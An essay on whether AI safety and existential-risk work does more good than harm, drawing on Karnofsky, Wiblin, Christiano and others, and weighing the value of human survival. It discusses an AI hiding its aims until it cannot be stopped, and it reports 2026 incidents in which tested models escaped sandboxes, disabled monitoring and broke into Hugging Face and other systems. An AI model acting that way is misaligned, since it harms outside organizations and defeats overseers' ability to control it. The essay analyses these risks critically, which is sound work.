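# Sign uncertainty in existential-risk work, and what it means for choosing a career

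## What sign uncertainty means and who has put the odds near even

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is positive or negative, that is, good or bad. The problem is especially acute in work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who try to reduce such risks aim to affect the very long-run future, and actions with such large and distant consequences can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Some of these people have concluded that their work is only slightly more likely to improve the long-run future than to damage it.

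Holden Karnofsky put numbers on that conclusion in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good. They recorded the episode, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in July 2025, and it came out on 30 October. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). About six months before the recording, he had joined Anthropic, which builds advanced AI systems.

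AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone on a well-defined AI safety project could be reasonably confident, say 60/40, that it was a net benefit, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Wiblin remembered people discussing the 51/49 ratio a lot ten years earlier, when any action had to pass through a "pinball machine" of intervening years before it had results. Karnofsky saw somewhat more clarity now, but not much. He thinks anyone who is trying to improve the next several billion years and feels confident of succeeding is wrong.

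Wiblin then granted that 51/49 might be realistic over a billion years. But he thought some of today's work had about 60/40 odds of being judged for the best when people look back in 20, 30 or 50 years. His examples were computer security, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model). Karnofsky more or less accepted this for the shorter period. For the effects that motivate most people to enter the field, he said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He expects the figure to shrink towards "50+ε%", where ε is an arbitrarily small quantity, as people learn of more considerations.

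So the two men disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because most of the gap comes from scope, meaning how much of the world and of the future an action is meant to affect and is judged by. Widening the scope brings in more effects, many of them in opposite directions, and the intended effect becomes a smaller part of the total. Karnofsky thinks this holds outside AI too, and that even handing out bed nets against malaria comes out very close to 50/50 if one counts all future generations. Counting them matters most to longtermists, who hold that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future.

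Karnofsky thinks people habitually overrate how robustly good their actions are, that is, how far an action would still look good on nearly every reasonable view of the facts. He expects further thought to revise their estimates, mostly downwards. Someone who expects that revision ought to lower their estimate now, and "worse than 51/49" can be read as Karnofsky's own adjustment of this kind. His view of unusual governance structures for AI companies shifted in the same direction. Some years ago he was keen on them, partly because little else seemed likely to turn out "sign-positive" and partly because such structures are hard to undo. By 2025 he was less keen, having come to see how many odd ways they can go wrong, though he still did not call them useless.

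Karnofsky has a large stake in how people judge this kind of work. His job at Anthropic was to advise the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI, much of it through the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing those risks. He is married to Anthropic's president and cofounder, and Wiblin put the family's holding in the tens of millions of dollars, conceivably the hundreds. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and told listeners to weigh his arguments without trusting him. The money could bias his estimate in either direction. Equity in an AI company gives him a motive to rate its safety work highly, which "worse than 51/49" does not do. But he also has a motive to put the odds near even, because if nearly all work on AI is about as likely to do harm as good, his job, which he acknowledged many people consider unethical, looks little worse than the alternatives.

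### Helping, expected value, and having any effect

A ratio such as 60/40 concerns sign alone and carries no information about size. Expected value takes in both: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Write p for the probability that a project helps and q for the probability that it does harm. Let G be the average gain when it helps and L the average loss when it harms. Outcomes in which the project changes nothing contribute zero, so

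expected value = pG − qL.

If gains and losses are the same size, a project with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming has an expected value slightly above zero. If the typical harm is ten times the typical gain, the expected value is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.39, so the project is a bad bet even though it will probably help. Conversely, a project with a 30% chance of gaining 10 and a 70% chance of losing 1 has an expected value of 2.3, even though it will probably do harm. The claims "it will probably help" and "its expected value is positive" therefore don't imply each other.

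Wiblin also thought that almost all of this work was overwhelmingly likely to make no difference in the end. His 60/40 odds applied only to the cases where it did. For example, a project with a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 6% chance of helping and a 4% chance of harming has 60/40 odds in its favour if it has any effect.

Wiblin used the ratio in two ways in the interview. His opening question compared "positive" with "neutral or harmful", and by that definition the project described above would score 6/94. A few minutes later he compared help with harm and left out the neutral cases. Karnofsky gave his own figure after the second version, so he more likely meant that one, but he did not specify. The ambiguity may shrink as the scope grows, because it is hard to be sure that any action leaves a billion years of history exactly as good as it would have been.

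According to a popular paraphrase, Karnofsky believes there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, which is close to the spirit of what he said but wrong in the details. His phrase "worse than 51/49" puts the unfavourable side above 49%, but if that side includes work that makes no difference, the chance of actual harm could be far below 49%. The paraphrase also omits the scope of his claim, although he had just agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with smaller ambitions. He gave no number for his own career, but said that he has to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact will be negative. In his closing remarks, however, he did use the rounder figure, telling listeners that the work might be 51/49 "on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity".

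According to the same episode's summary, Karnofsky also puts the odds at roughly 50/50 that the arrival of human-level AI goes well even if humanity stays reckless. This figure is easy to mistake for the earlier one, but it is a forecast about the world and doesn't measure whether any given person's work makes the good outcome more likely.

### Other published estimates

Few people have published a probability that AI safety work does more harm than good. Karnofsky gave another estimate for a narrower class of actions, those that affect AI policy. He argued that most of them push towards either concentrating power or spreading it, and that either direction could turn out to be wrong. He put the chance that such an action is negative at "approaching 50%", and added that most work on AI, including technical research, has some influence on policy.

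The other explicit figure is more favourable. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) put the probability that AI safety efforts have been net positive so far at "maybe 60%". He said he had no properly considered view and held the figure with "very low credal resilience", meaning that a new argument or piece of evidence could easily shift it. The figure appears in a footnote that is mainly about what struck him as overconfidence in the field, which he thought could bias people towards acting.

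Schmied's 60% and Karnofsky's figure answer different questions. Schmied was judging the combined efforts of a whole field up to 2026. Karnofsky was talking about one person choosing projects, and he allowed that a general expansion of the field would probably do better than 51/49. They also give weight to different arguments. Schmied left several ideas off his main list because he found them too implausible or too confusing to count as major factors, including doubts about whether the future is worth having and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Far-fetched arguments like these are a large part of what Karnofsky expects to move the odds towards even. When a reader asked whether new items were likely to turn up, Schmied replied that everything on the list had been known in principle for several years, but that there were so many possible considerations that he doubted anyone had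 found them all.

Other writers have taken a position on the sign without offering a probability. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected passages from Karnofsky and others in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the possible harms against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. If he is right, an estimate of 51% is no better founded than one of 60%. In a passage in *Quotes*, Wei Dai claims that work on safety problems which company leaders and governments already understand has "low or even negative expected value", because solving those problems leads companies to release dangerous systems sooner. Since Dai's claim is about expected value, it is consistent with such work usually doing a little good and occasionally doing a great deal of harm.

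All of these figures are personal judgements, not measurements. We can check a weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain" against the weather on hundreds of days. To check Karnofsky's figure, we would have to compare the whole future with the one that would have followed if somebody had chosen a different job, and nobody can observe that second future. Wiblin's shorter horizon makes checking a little easier, since people in 2050 will know whether a catastrophe happened, though they will still have to guess what a particular research programme contributed. I would not read anything into the difference between 51% and 50.1%. Karnofsky's number means that he leans very slightly towards thinking the work is good.

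### Wiblin's 2016 lecture

I can't point to a single source for the talk of 51/49 that Wiblin remembered from a decade earlier, but he lectured on the same problem in August 2016 at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good). The lecture, *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (Wiblin, 2016), did not use the ratio. The closest he came was saying that if we cannot predict the effects of our actions "even on a balance of probability standard", the actions are probably not very valuable in the first place. A balance of probability means more likely than not, so a 51/49 project would barely meet that standard.

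The lecture opened with a Chinese fable, which appears in the fuller *Transcript* (2017). A man's horse runs away, then comes back with a second, finer horse. His son falls while riding it and breaks a hip, and the injury keeps him out of a war that kills nine in ten of the men who go. The neighbours judge each event good or bad, and each time the next event reverses their judgement.

Wiblin's argument for caring about distant effects began with an idea he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Almost all the matter and energy in the universe currently produces nothing of value, and people could one day organize it in ways that are extremely good or extremely bad. The stakes are then so large that they dominate any expected-value calculation. Wiblin thought a weaker premise was enough. If more than about ten generations (his ballpark figure) are still to come, the effects on them probably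 outweigh the effects on people alive today, even after a discount for being harder to predict. He also took from Bostrom the rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome. So long as humanity avoids extinction and inescapable dictatorship, later generations can correct its other mistakes.

He then questioned what he took to be effective altruists' usual strategy of making people richer, healthier and better educated on the assumption that they will then cope better with whatever comes. This works well if the main threats are natural ones such as asteroids. Wiblin thought people posed a greater danger than nature, by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred, and greater capability helps people create problems as well as solve them. His example was the Soviet Union, whose rapid industrialization from the late 1920s lifted millions out of poverty but also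 strengthened Stalin and gave the world a second nuclear power within a few years of the first.

Whether faster growth is good on balance depends, he said, on where the risk comes from. If the danger lies in the gap between inventing a weapon and learning to live with it, faster progress helps by shortening that gap, but if the danger is that change comes faster than people can prepare for it, slower progress is safer. He could find no overwhelming argument either way and did not claim to know which model is right, but he still thought that reducing poverty was probably good overall, if perhaps less good than it first appears.

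Wiblin recommended selectively speeding up the things that humanity most needs to have early and that seem least likely to backfire. Chess players cannot see through to checkmate, so they look for nearer signs of a strong position, such as control of the board. Wiblin wanted similar signposts for the long-term future, and he favoured peace between nations, enhanced human intelligence, wider moral concern and solutions to the AI alignment problem. He warned that all of this might be misguided. Nine years later, Karnofsky used alignment research as an example of a project that "seems really nice" and could still do tremendous harm.

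## How work meant to reduce AI risk can do harm

Karnofsky and Wiblin found half a dozen ways for even alignment research to backfire, and Schmied's list adds several more. In nearly all of them, the harm comes from how other people react. A researcher does competent work, and then somebody else copies it, relaxes because of it, makes money from it or organizes against it. The harm is hard to see from inside the project because everything there may be going well.

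### Displacing a better approach

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky described a hypothetical case in which a team does harm without doing anything wrong. The team finds a way to detect whether an AI system is scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Other researchers get excited and try the new method instead of a different one. The new method fails, and the one they passed over would have worked.

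A popular method that fails does serious damage only if the researchers who switched to it would otherwise have made a rival method work in time. If there are enough researchers and enough time to try both, the main loss is the money spent on salaries.

Someone asked Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, to imagine that a hundred years on his work had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain why. His most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job. Newcomers might feel they had to engage with his writing before anyone took them seriously, and some would find that annoying enough to stay away. He might also get the credit for ideas that others would have developed further.

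He next suggested that he might persuade people of things that turn out to be false. If he is 80% sure of a claim and persuades everyone, there is still a 20% chance that he has misled them. Over ten unrelated claims like this, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. He would still be right about eight of the ten on average, so persuading people is still worthwhile on average unless his mistakes do much more harm than his correct claims do good.

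### False security

A method that works can also do harm. Karnofsky worries that partial success will make people think the problem is closer to solved than it is, and so move on to other things. Schmied adds the risk of "safety-washing", in which weak or misleading safety work makes a company look more responsible than it is.

People have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop at OpenAI. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Critics object that this rewards answers for looking good to the raters. They say a model with a deeper fault may stop showing symptoms, so developers lose their reason to look for the cause. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want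 to study the faults, and that a company without RLHF would patch the symptoms with some cruder method. He also doubts that superficial problems lead people to fix deeper ones.

His reply works less well for a system that behaves perfectly. Karnofsky thinks the best strategy for an AI system that wants power may be to do nothing suspicious. It would stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and act only when nobody could stop it. Such a system would pass a test for bad behaviour, just as a safe one would. Testers would therefore learn very little from a clean result, and the danger would grow as people put more trust in the test.

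AI companies met a cruder version of this problem in 2026 when they monitored agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). Anyone who took a lack of alerts as a sign of good behaviour could have been mistaken. The false security did not last in this case, because OpenAI found the problem and published it.

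### Speeding up AI development

Safety research can make AI systems more useful. Companies earn money from useful systems and spend it on building more powerful ones, which may arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Schmied notes that people used to criticize RLHF for this and now criticize interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) as well. A company that understands its model, or can show that the model passes demanding tests, can sell it for more purposes.

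RLHF is again the case with the most detailed argument behind it. Christiano worked on it because he thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they like. He expected problems once people could no longer judge the actions, and wanted a working version so that researchers could study those problems and develop remedies. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

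Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had built it to talk directly with the public and made it easy to use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

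Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared definitions. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was a 2–5% increase, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money did three to five times as much to hasten AGI as other spending on AI. If the effect scales in proportion, one or two weeks becomes three to ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than you would expect from the money alone.

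The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is thin. OpenAI had released two versions of an earlier model a few months apart, one trained on selected examples and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave some support to Habryka's side, because it behaved so badly in early 2023 that one comment in the same thread called it economically unviable. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, although this rested on an outsider's guess.

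Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that making something happen sooner is a real effect, and in most of science the main effect anyone has. He added that a harmful side effect makes the work harmful overall only if it outweighs the benefits. His logic is right, but the sizes of the benefits and harms are still in dispute. His own "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had cut the time to powerful AI by a few days.

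He was also unsure that the extra days would have been worth much. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly when they noticed their mistake. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, so slow progress followed by a rapid catch-up could be worse than steady progress. One reader replied that it would be better still if everyone chose not to rush after the slow start.

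Safety concerns may also have sped up AI by helping to create the companies that build it. Schmied calls this the most infamous example, and says that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings that AI could be the most consequential technology in history put some listeners off, but convince others that they should build it before a more careless rival does. Awareness campaigns attract funders, and training programmes supply staff. People can also move from safety work to founding such a company, as Dario Amodei did. He managed Christiano at OpenAI in 2017 and persuaded him to test RLHF with real human ratings from the start. He later cofounded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

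Karnofsky thinks many of the players in the AI race don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Critics of safety-minded people at AI companies often see the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first, but he thinks this explains almost nothing. He told 80,000 Hours that even if everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace, but he thinks the departure would do harm on balance, because companies like Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and show the public what advanced AI can do.

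Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large stake in the company, so this view is convenient for him, though that doesn't make it false. He is also addressing a different question from the one Schmied's example raises. He is talking about people leaving a crowded industry in 2025, but when DeepMind and OpenAI began, there may have been far fewer rivals ready to take their place. He also concedes that leaving would slow AI down a little, which implies that staying speeds it up a little.

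Slowing down can also add risk if only the cautious companies do it, because the careless ones then take the lead. Schmied left this risk off his main list because it seemed less pressing now that Anthropic was in front and fewer people feared that China would soon overtake the United States.

Christiano's more general defence is that even if he worked full-time on making AI more powerful, he would be a small part of a huge effort, whereas he is a much larger part of the small effort on alignment. Whatever he adds to capabilities by accident should therefore be small next to what he adds to safety. But safety researchers think they understand something important about AI that the rest of the field has missed. If they are right, they could speed up the field out of proportion to their numbers, which would weaken this defence.

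Some defenders of safety work doubt that a world without it would be safer. They argue that nobody there would have studied interpretability or robustness (making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions), while companies would presumably still be racing to build powerful AI. But this thought experiment also removes whatever safety concerns contributed to the founding of the three companies. Companies would also have done some of the robustness and interpretability work themselves, since it helps them sell their products. Because the comparison is between two whole histories of the past fifteen years or so, intuitions about the imaginary one deserve little weight.

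### Giving control to the wrong people

An aligned system does what its operators want, and they may use it to do harm. Wiblin gave the example of a group that uses alignment research to direct its AI reliably and then seizes power. Without that research, the group might have held back for fear that an AI it could not control would turn on it. Karnofsky agreed and added that human rulers might be more likely than AI systems to inflict suffering on purpose. Schmied observes that many safety interventions in effect make a human takeover more likely relative to an AI takeover, and that a human takeover might be worse.

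In policy, this becomes a choice between centralizing and dispersing power over AI. If a government allowed only one or two licensed projects to use large amounts of computing power, there would be fewer places from which a misaligned system could escape, less pressure to race, and fewer developers for regulators to watch. But whoever controlled those projects would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for anyone to seize power, but it creates more chances for a misaligned system to escape and more opportunities for criminals and terrorists to misuse AI.

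Let m be the amount by which the licensing law lowers the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and h the amount by which it raises the chance of a human seizure of power. Let w be how bad the seizure would be compared with the AI catastrophe, so that w = 1 means equally bad. Counting only these two outcomes, the law does good if

m > w × h.

Suppose m is 2 percentage points and w is 1. Then the law is good if it raises the risk of a seizure by 1 point and bad if it raises that risk by 3. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, and people also disagree about w, which depends partly on how good a future they expect under human or AI control.

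This trade-off is why Karnofsky estimates that a policy effect has a nearly 50% chance of being negative. He applies the same reasoning to technical work because findings about how hard alignment is will influence which laws look necessary. The trade-off makes the odds nearly even only if the shift in power matters more than the work's other effects and nobody knows which direction of shift is better. A technique that greatly lowered the risk from misaligned AI and shifted power only slightly would be more likely to do good.

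Wiblin suggested looking for policies that reduce one danger without adding much to the other, or preparing policies of both kinds and choosing when it becomes clear which threat is larger. Karnofsky distrusts keeping options open in this way. A company that preserves an option will decide for itself how to use it, but a government's new power passes to whoever wins office next, and their aims may be quite different. He has wondered whether it would be easier to agree on getting through the arrival of advanced AI without large changes in who holds power. He suggested that this might cause less conflict, but did not claim it would be the best outcome.

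OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have publicly favoured dispersal. They wrote that distributing power widely would make the future safer because more of the world could help build defences. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they compared AI to cars, which society made safer through better roads and seat-belt laws without stopping people from driving. The comparison suits dangers that people can learn from gradually, but it is less helpful if a single accident could do irreversible harm. OpenAI also makes money by releasing its products widely, which gives it a financial reason to favour dispersal.

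### Making enemies

People in global health mostly agree on the goal, since nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, Karnofsky said, some coalition is always working toward the exact opposite of what you want. A campaign for stricter rules can therefore also mobilize people who want looser ones. Schmied lists political polarization among his main worries. If safety becomes one political camp's cause, the other may oppose even measures it would once have accepted. Neither Schmied nor Karnofsky offers evidence of how often this has happened.

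The same thing can happen between countries. Karnofsky would like the United States to keep its lead in AI, partly because a country that is well ahead could offer its rivals a deal to slow down. If the countries were nearly level, one of them might win by breaking the deal. But Wiblin had heard criticism that some of Anthropic's statements are very aggressive towards China, and he feared that the risk of a pre-emptive war would rise substantially if China's leaders came to think America meant to use its lead to crush them. Karnofsky said he would not support that aim either, but the Chinese government will respond to the intentions it perceives, so a policy meant to make an agreement possible could help to start a war.

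A safety researcher may do harm by annoying just one person. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had heard many stories of somebody who did great safety work but badly annoyed a particular individual. He said he mentally adds that this might be the reason humanity goes extinct. This could happen if the researcher irritated an executive or official who then discounted the researcher's warnings, and perhaps those of the whole field, when making an important decision. Karnofsky named nobody, so the stories can't be checked.

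Wiblin pointed out that tactless people do damage in every line of work. Karnofsky replied that it is easier to turn someone against you in AI because people have rival views of what would be good. It probably also matters that a few companies and officials make many of the important decisions. But a chance conversation can win an official over as well as put them off, so unless safety researchers are more irritating than persuasive, this concentration makes outcomes depend more on luck without making them worse on average.

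### Safety tests that reached real systems

The harm in the cases so far is mostly debatable, but in the summer of 2026, models under evaluation broke into the systems of real organizations. According to OpenAI's technical report on the best-known incident, the company runs evaluations to make its models safer. In July it was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

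SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and accessed private repositories and credentials. The harm to customers appears to have been limited. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and it found no effect on other customers' models or data.

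Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. In one case, a Claude model published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials exposed by one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure, SC Media reports. Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google traced their cases to misconfigured tests that left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them, and some had to clean up websites that agents had altered.

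California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then. International Business Times UK points out that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

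Safety evaluations have harmed outsiders who never agreed to take part. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes that complaint, arguing that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The incidents cannot show whether evaluations do more harm than good overall.

The harm is easier to count than the benefit, because investigators can list the machines that an agent entered but not the accidents that a company prevented by learning in a test what its model would do. If OpenAI had skipped the tests, a similar model might have done something worse after release. But OpenAI says in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have caught this behaviour. If so, the test created a danger that customers using the model would not have.

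The lessons from the attack could outweigh the damage. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", promised better isolation and monitoring, and published its findings. But California alleges that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The lawsuit could force companies to test more carefully, but because it draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, other companies may decide to disclose less.

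California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. If he is right, the incident is better evidence of carelessness than of sign uncertainty. A company can fix an insecure sandbox without giving up evaluations. Sign uncertainty concerns the effects that would remain even if everyone took proper care. For example, evaluations might reassure people too much or help developers build stronger models.

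### Hidden failure and having no effect

The break-ins at least came to light. Often a project can fail to help, or make things worse, while the people running it think it is going well. Some writers on AI safety call this hidden failure. They treat a project's impact as the product of two factors:

impact = adoption × effectiveness.

Adoption is how widely people use the work, which a team can see in downloads, citations, grants and praise. Effectiveness is how much the work reduces the risk when people use it, and a team may get no feedback on that. An ordinary business soon learns that something is wrong because customers stop paying. An AI safety team can address a problem that contributes little to the risk, or produce a solution that is technically new but doesn't help, and still receive its next grant. Wider adoption adds nothing if the work has no effect on the risk, and it does more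 harm if the work increases the risk, even though the team sees the growing use as success.

Karnofsky described a case of zero effectiveness, although he did not use the term. If three of ten AI companies with equally capable models make theirs impossible to steal, a government that wants a model will steal one from the other seven. Even excellent security work at those three companies has little safety benefit until nearly all ten are secure. Protecting models against sabotage is different, because three reliable models are much better than none even if attackers have corrupted the rest.

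Karnofsky is enthusiastic about how concrete the field has become. Researchers used to struggle to tell whether they were making progress, and now they can usually tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves. That is useful, but a team can still solve its chosen problem without noticing that the risk hasn't changed.

For people who make a serious effort to do good, Christiano considers "work doesn't matter" a far more important possibility than "work was net bad". He thinks changing the world a lot usually takes great effort, so he doubts that people often do it by accident. When effective altruists worry about some large accidental harm, he finds that the numbers usually don't support the worry. He accepts that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, through unpredictable chains of events. But such accidents are as likely to help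 as to hurt, so they give little reason to prefer one project over another.

He makes exceptions for attempts to gain political power and for work designed to undermine other people's plans. He also has some sympathy for extreme caution in biosecurity, where doing damage seems easier than preventing it. Those exceptions cover some of the work described in this section, including much of the policy work that shifts power over AI from one group to another. They don't cover most technical research, where he would advise worrying first about whether the work will achieve anything.

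Someone who discussed this with Christiano agreed that irrelevance was the bigger concern but still wanted people to look out for harm. AI began as the sort of project a well-meaning person might take up, because intelligence is useful and building more of it seems good. If that project has a serious chance of ending in catastrophe, good intentions and competent work are weak evidence that the next project in the same field will be harmless. The same person added that people in the field think a lot about whether their work will matter and much less about whether it could make things worse.

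## Whether preventing extinction is itself good

Even if a project avoids all of these problems and makes human extinction less likely, it can still be bad, because the future it preserves may contain more bad than good. Several writers have debated this possibility at length.

Let V be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and A its expected value if humanity dies out. Ignoring side effects, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by r is worth

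r × (V − A).

If V is lower than A, the project does harm by succeeding.

People often treat preventing extinction as a special case among attempts to influence the distant future, because it raises the chance that civilization will exist at all. On this reasoning, which appears in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, preventing extinction is good as long as the future's expected value is positive. The Sentience Institute points out that making it a priority requires assuming that this value is highly positive.

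Some philosophers think humanity's existence also has value of its own, apart from how well anyone's life goes. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses recent arguments for this view. Someone who accepts them has a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on forecasting welfare, but would presumably still have to weigh that reason against any future suffering.

### The case for survival

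In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz judge a future mostly by adding up the welfare of every sentient being in it. They expect nearly all future sentient beings to live in scenarios where our descendants settle other planets, so they concentrate on whether that settlement would go well.

Their main argument is about what those descendants will want, since they will have much more powerful tools for getting it. The descendants might want what we would want after long reflection, or things we would consider neither good nor bad. They might also want exactly what we would consider bad, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this very unlikely, because exact opposites are a tiny fraction of all possible preferences. Deliberate effort should therefore improve the future on the whole.

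Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the objection that people do a lot of harm without intending to. Nobody developed factory farming in order to hurt animals, for example. But they expect a being designed for some task to feel much less, good or bad, than one designed purely to be happy or to suffer. So even if most of our descendants cared nothing for the beings that worked for them, the happiness that a minority deliberately created might outweigh the suffering that the rest caused by accident.

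Competition could also eliminate concern for others before any of this happens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with Paul Christiano's view that evolution will favour patience over selfishness in the long run. Patient altruists would gather resources and resist selfish rivals because doing so serves their aims. Anthony DiGiovanni replies in a 2021 critique of the paper that patient agents need not be kind, because a sadist can plan ahead too. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who also wrote a critical response, recommend DiGiovanni's critique.

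Preventing extinction leaves the decision about settling space to later generations, who may be wiser and could stay on Earth if they concluded that settling it would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this "option value" little weight. They argue that people wise and unselfish enough to hold back would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and that the indifferent or malicious rulers behind the worst futures would go ahead regardless. In their model, where the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some people should work on preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

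### What would happen without us

The value of A need not be zero. If humanity died out, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might settle the region we would have occupied. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to share fewer of our considered values than our own descendants would. This should reassure pessimists in particular, because if they think human settlement would be bad, they should expect the alternative to be worse.

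DiGiovanni calculated how much worse than us other settlers would have to be for human survival to be the lesser evil. If p is the probability that others settle space if we don't, and their settlement would be x times as bad as ours, then p × x must be greater than 1. With a 50% chance of other settlers, they would have to be more than twice as bad as us, and with a 10% chance, more than ten times. They would also start later, since another species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions. They could therefore reach less of space and do less damage. Nobody has any evidence about x, because humans are the only example of a species that might settle space.

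Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this could outweigh the suffering our descendants cause, even for someone whose main concern is suffering. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, partly because people who mean to help might do so by spreading life, and suffering with it. Both ratios are guesses, and replacing the first with the second is enough to reverse the result of the calculation.

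Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a stronger argument about side effects. Work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The survivors might hold worse values, or develop AI in a hurried arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the long-run benefit of preventing these smaller disasters at about half that of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that peace and cooperation are valuable but thinks that anyone who wants them should promote them directly.

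### Weighing suffering against happiness

DiGiovanni's deepest objection is to adding happiness and suffering into a single total, where enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. For example, a world of a billion people with wonderful lives, each worth 100, has a total of 100 billion. A second world has ten billion people in unrelieved agony, each life worth −100, and 1.2 trillion people whose lives are just worth living, at 1 each. Its total is 200 billion, so simple addition ranks it above the first. Philosophers call this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

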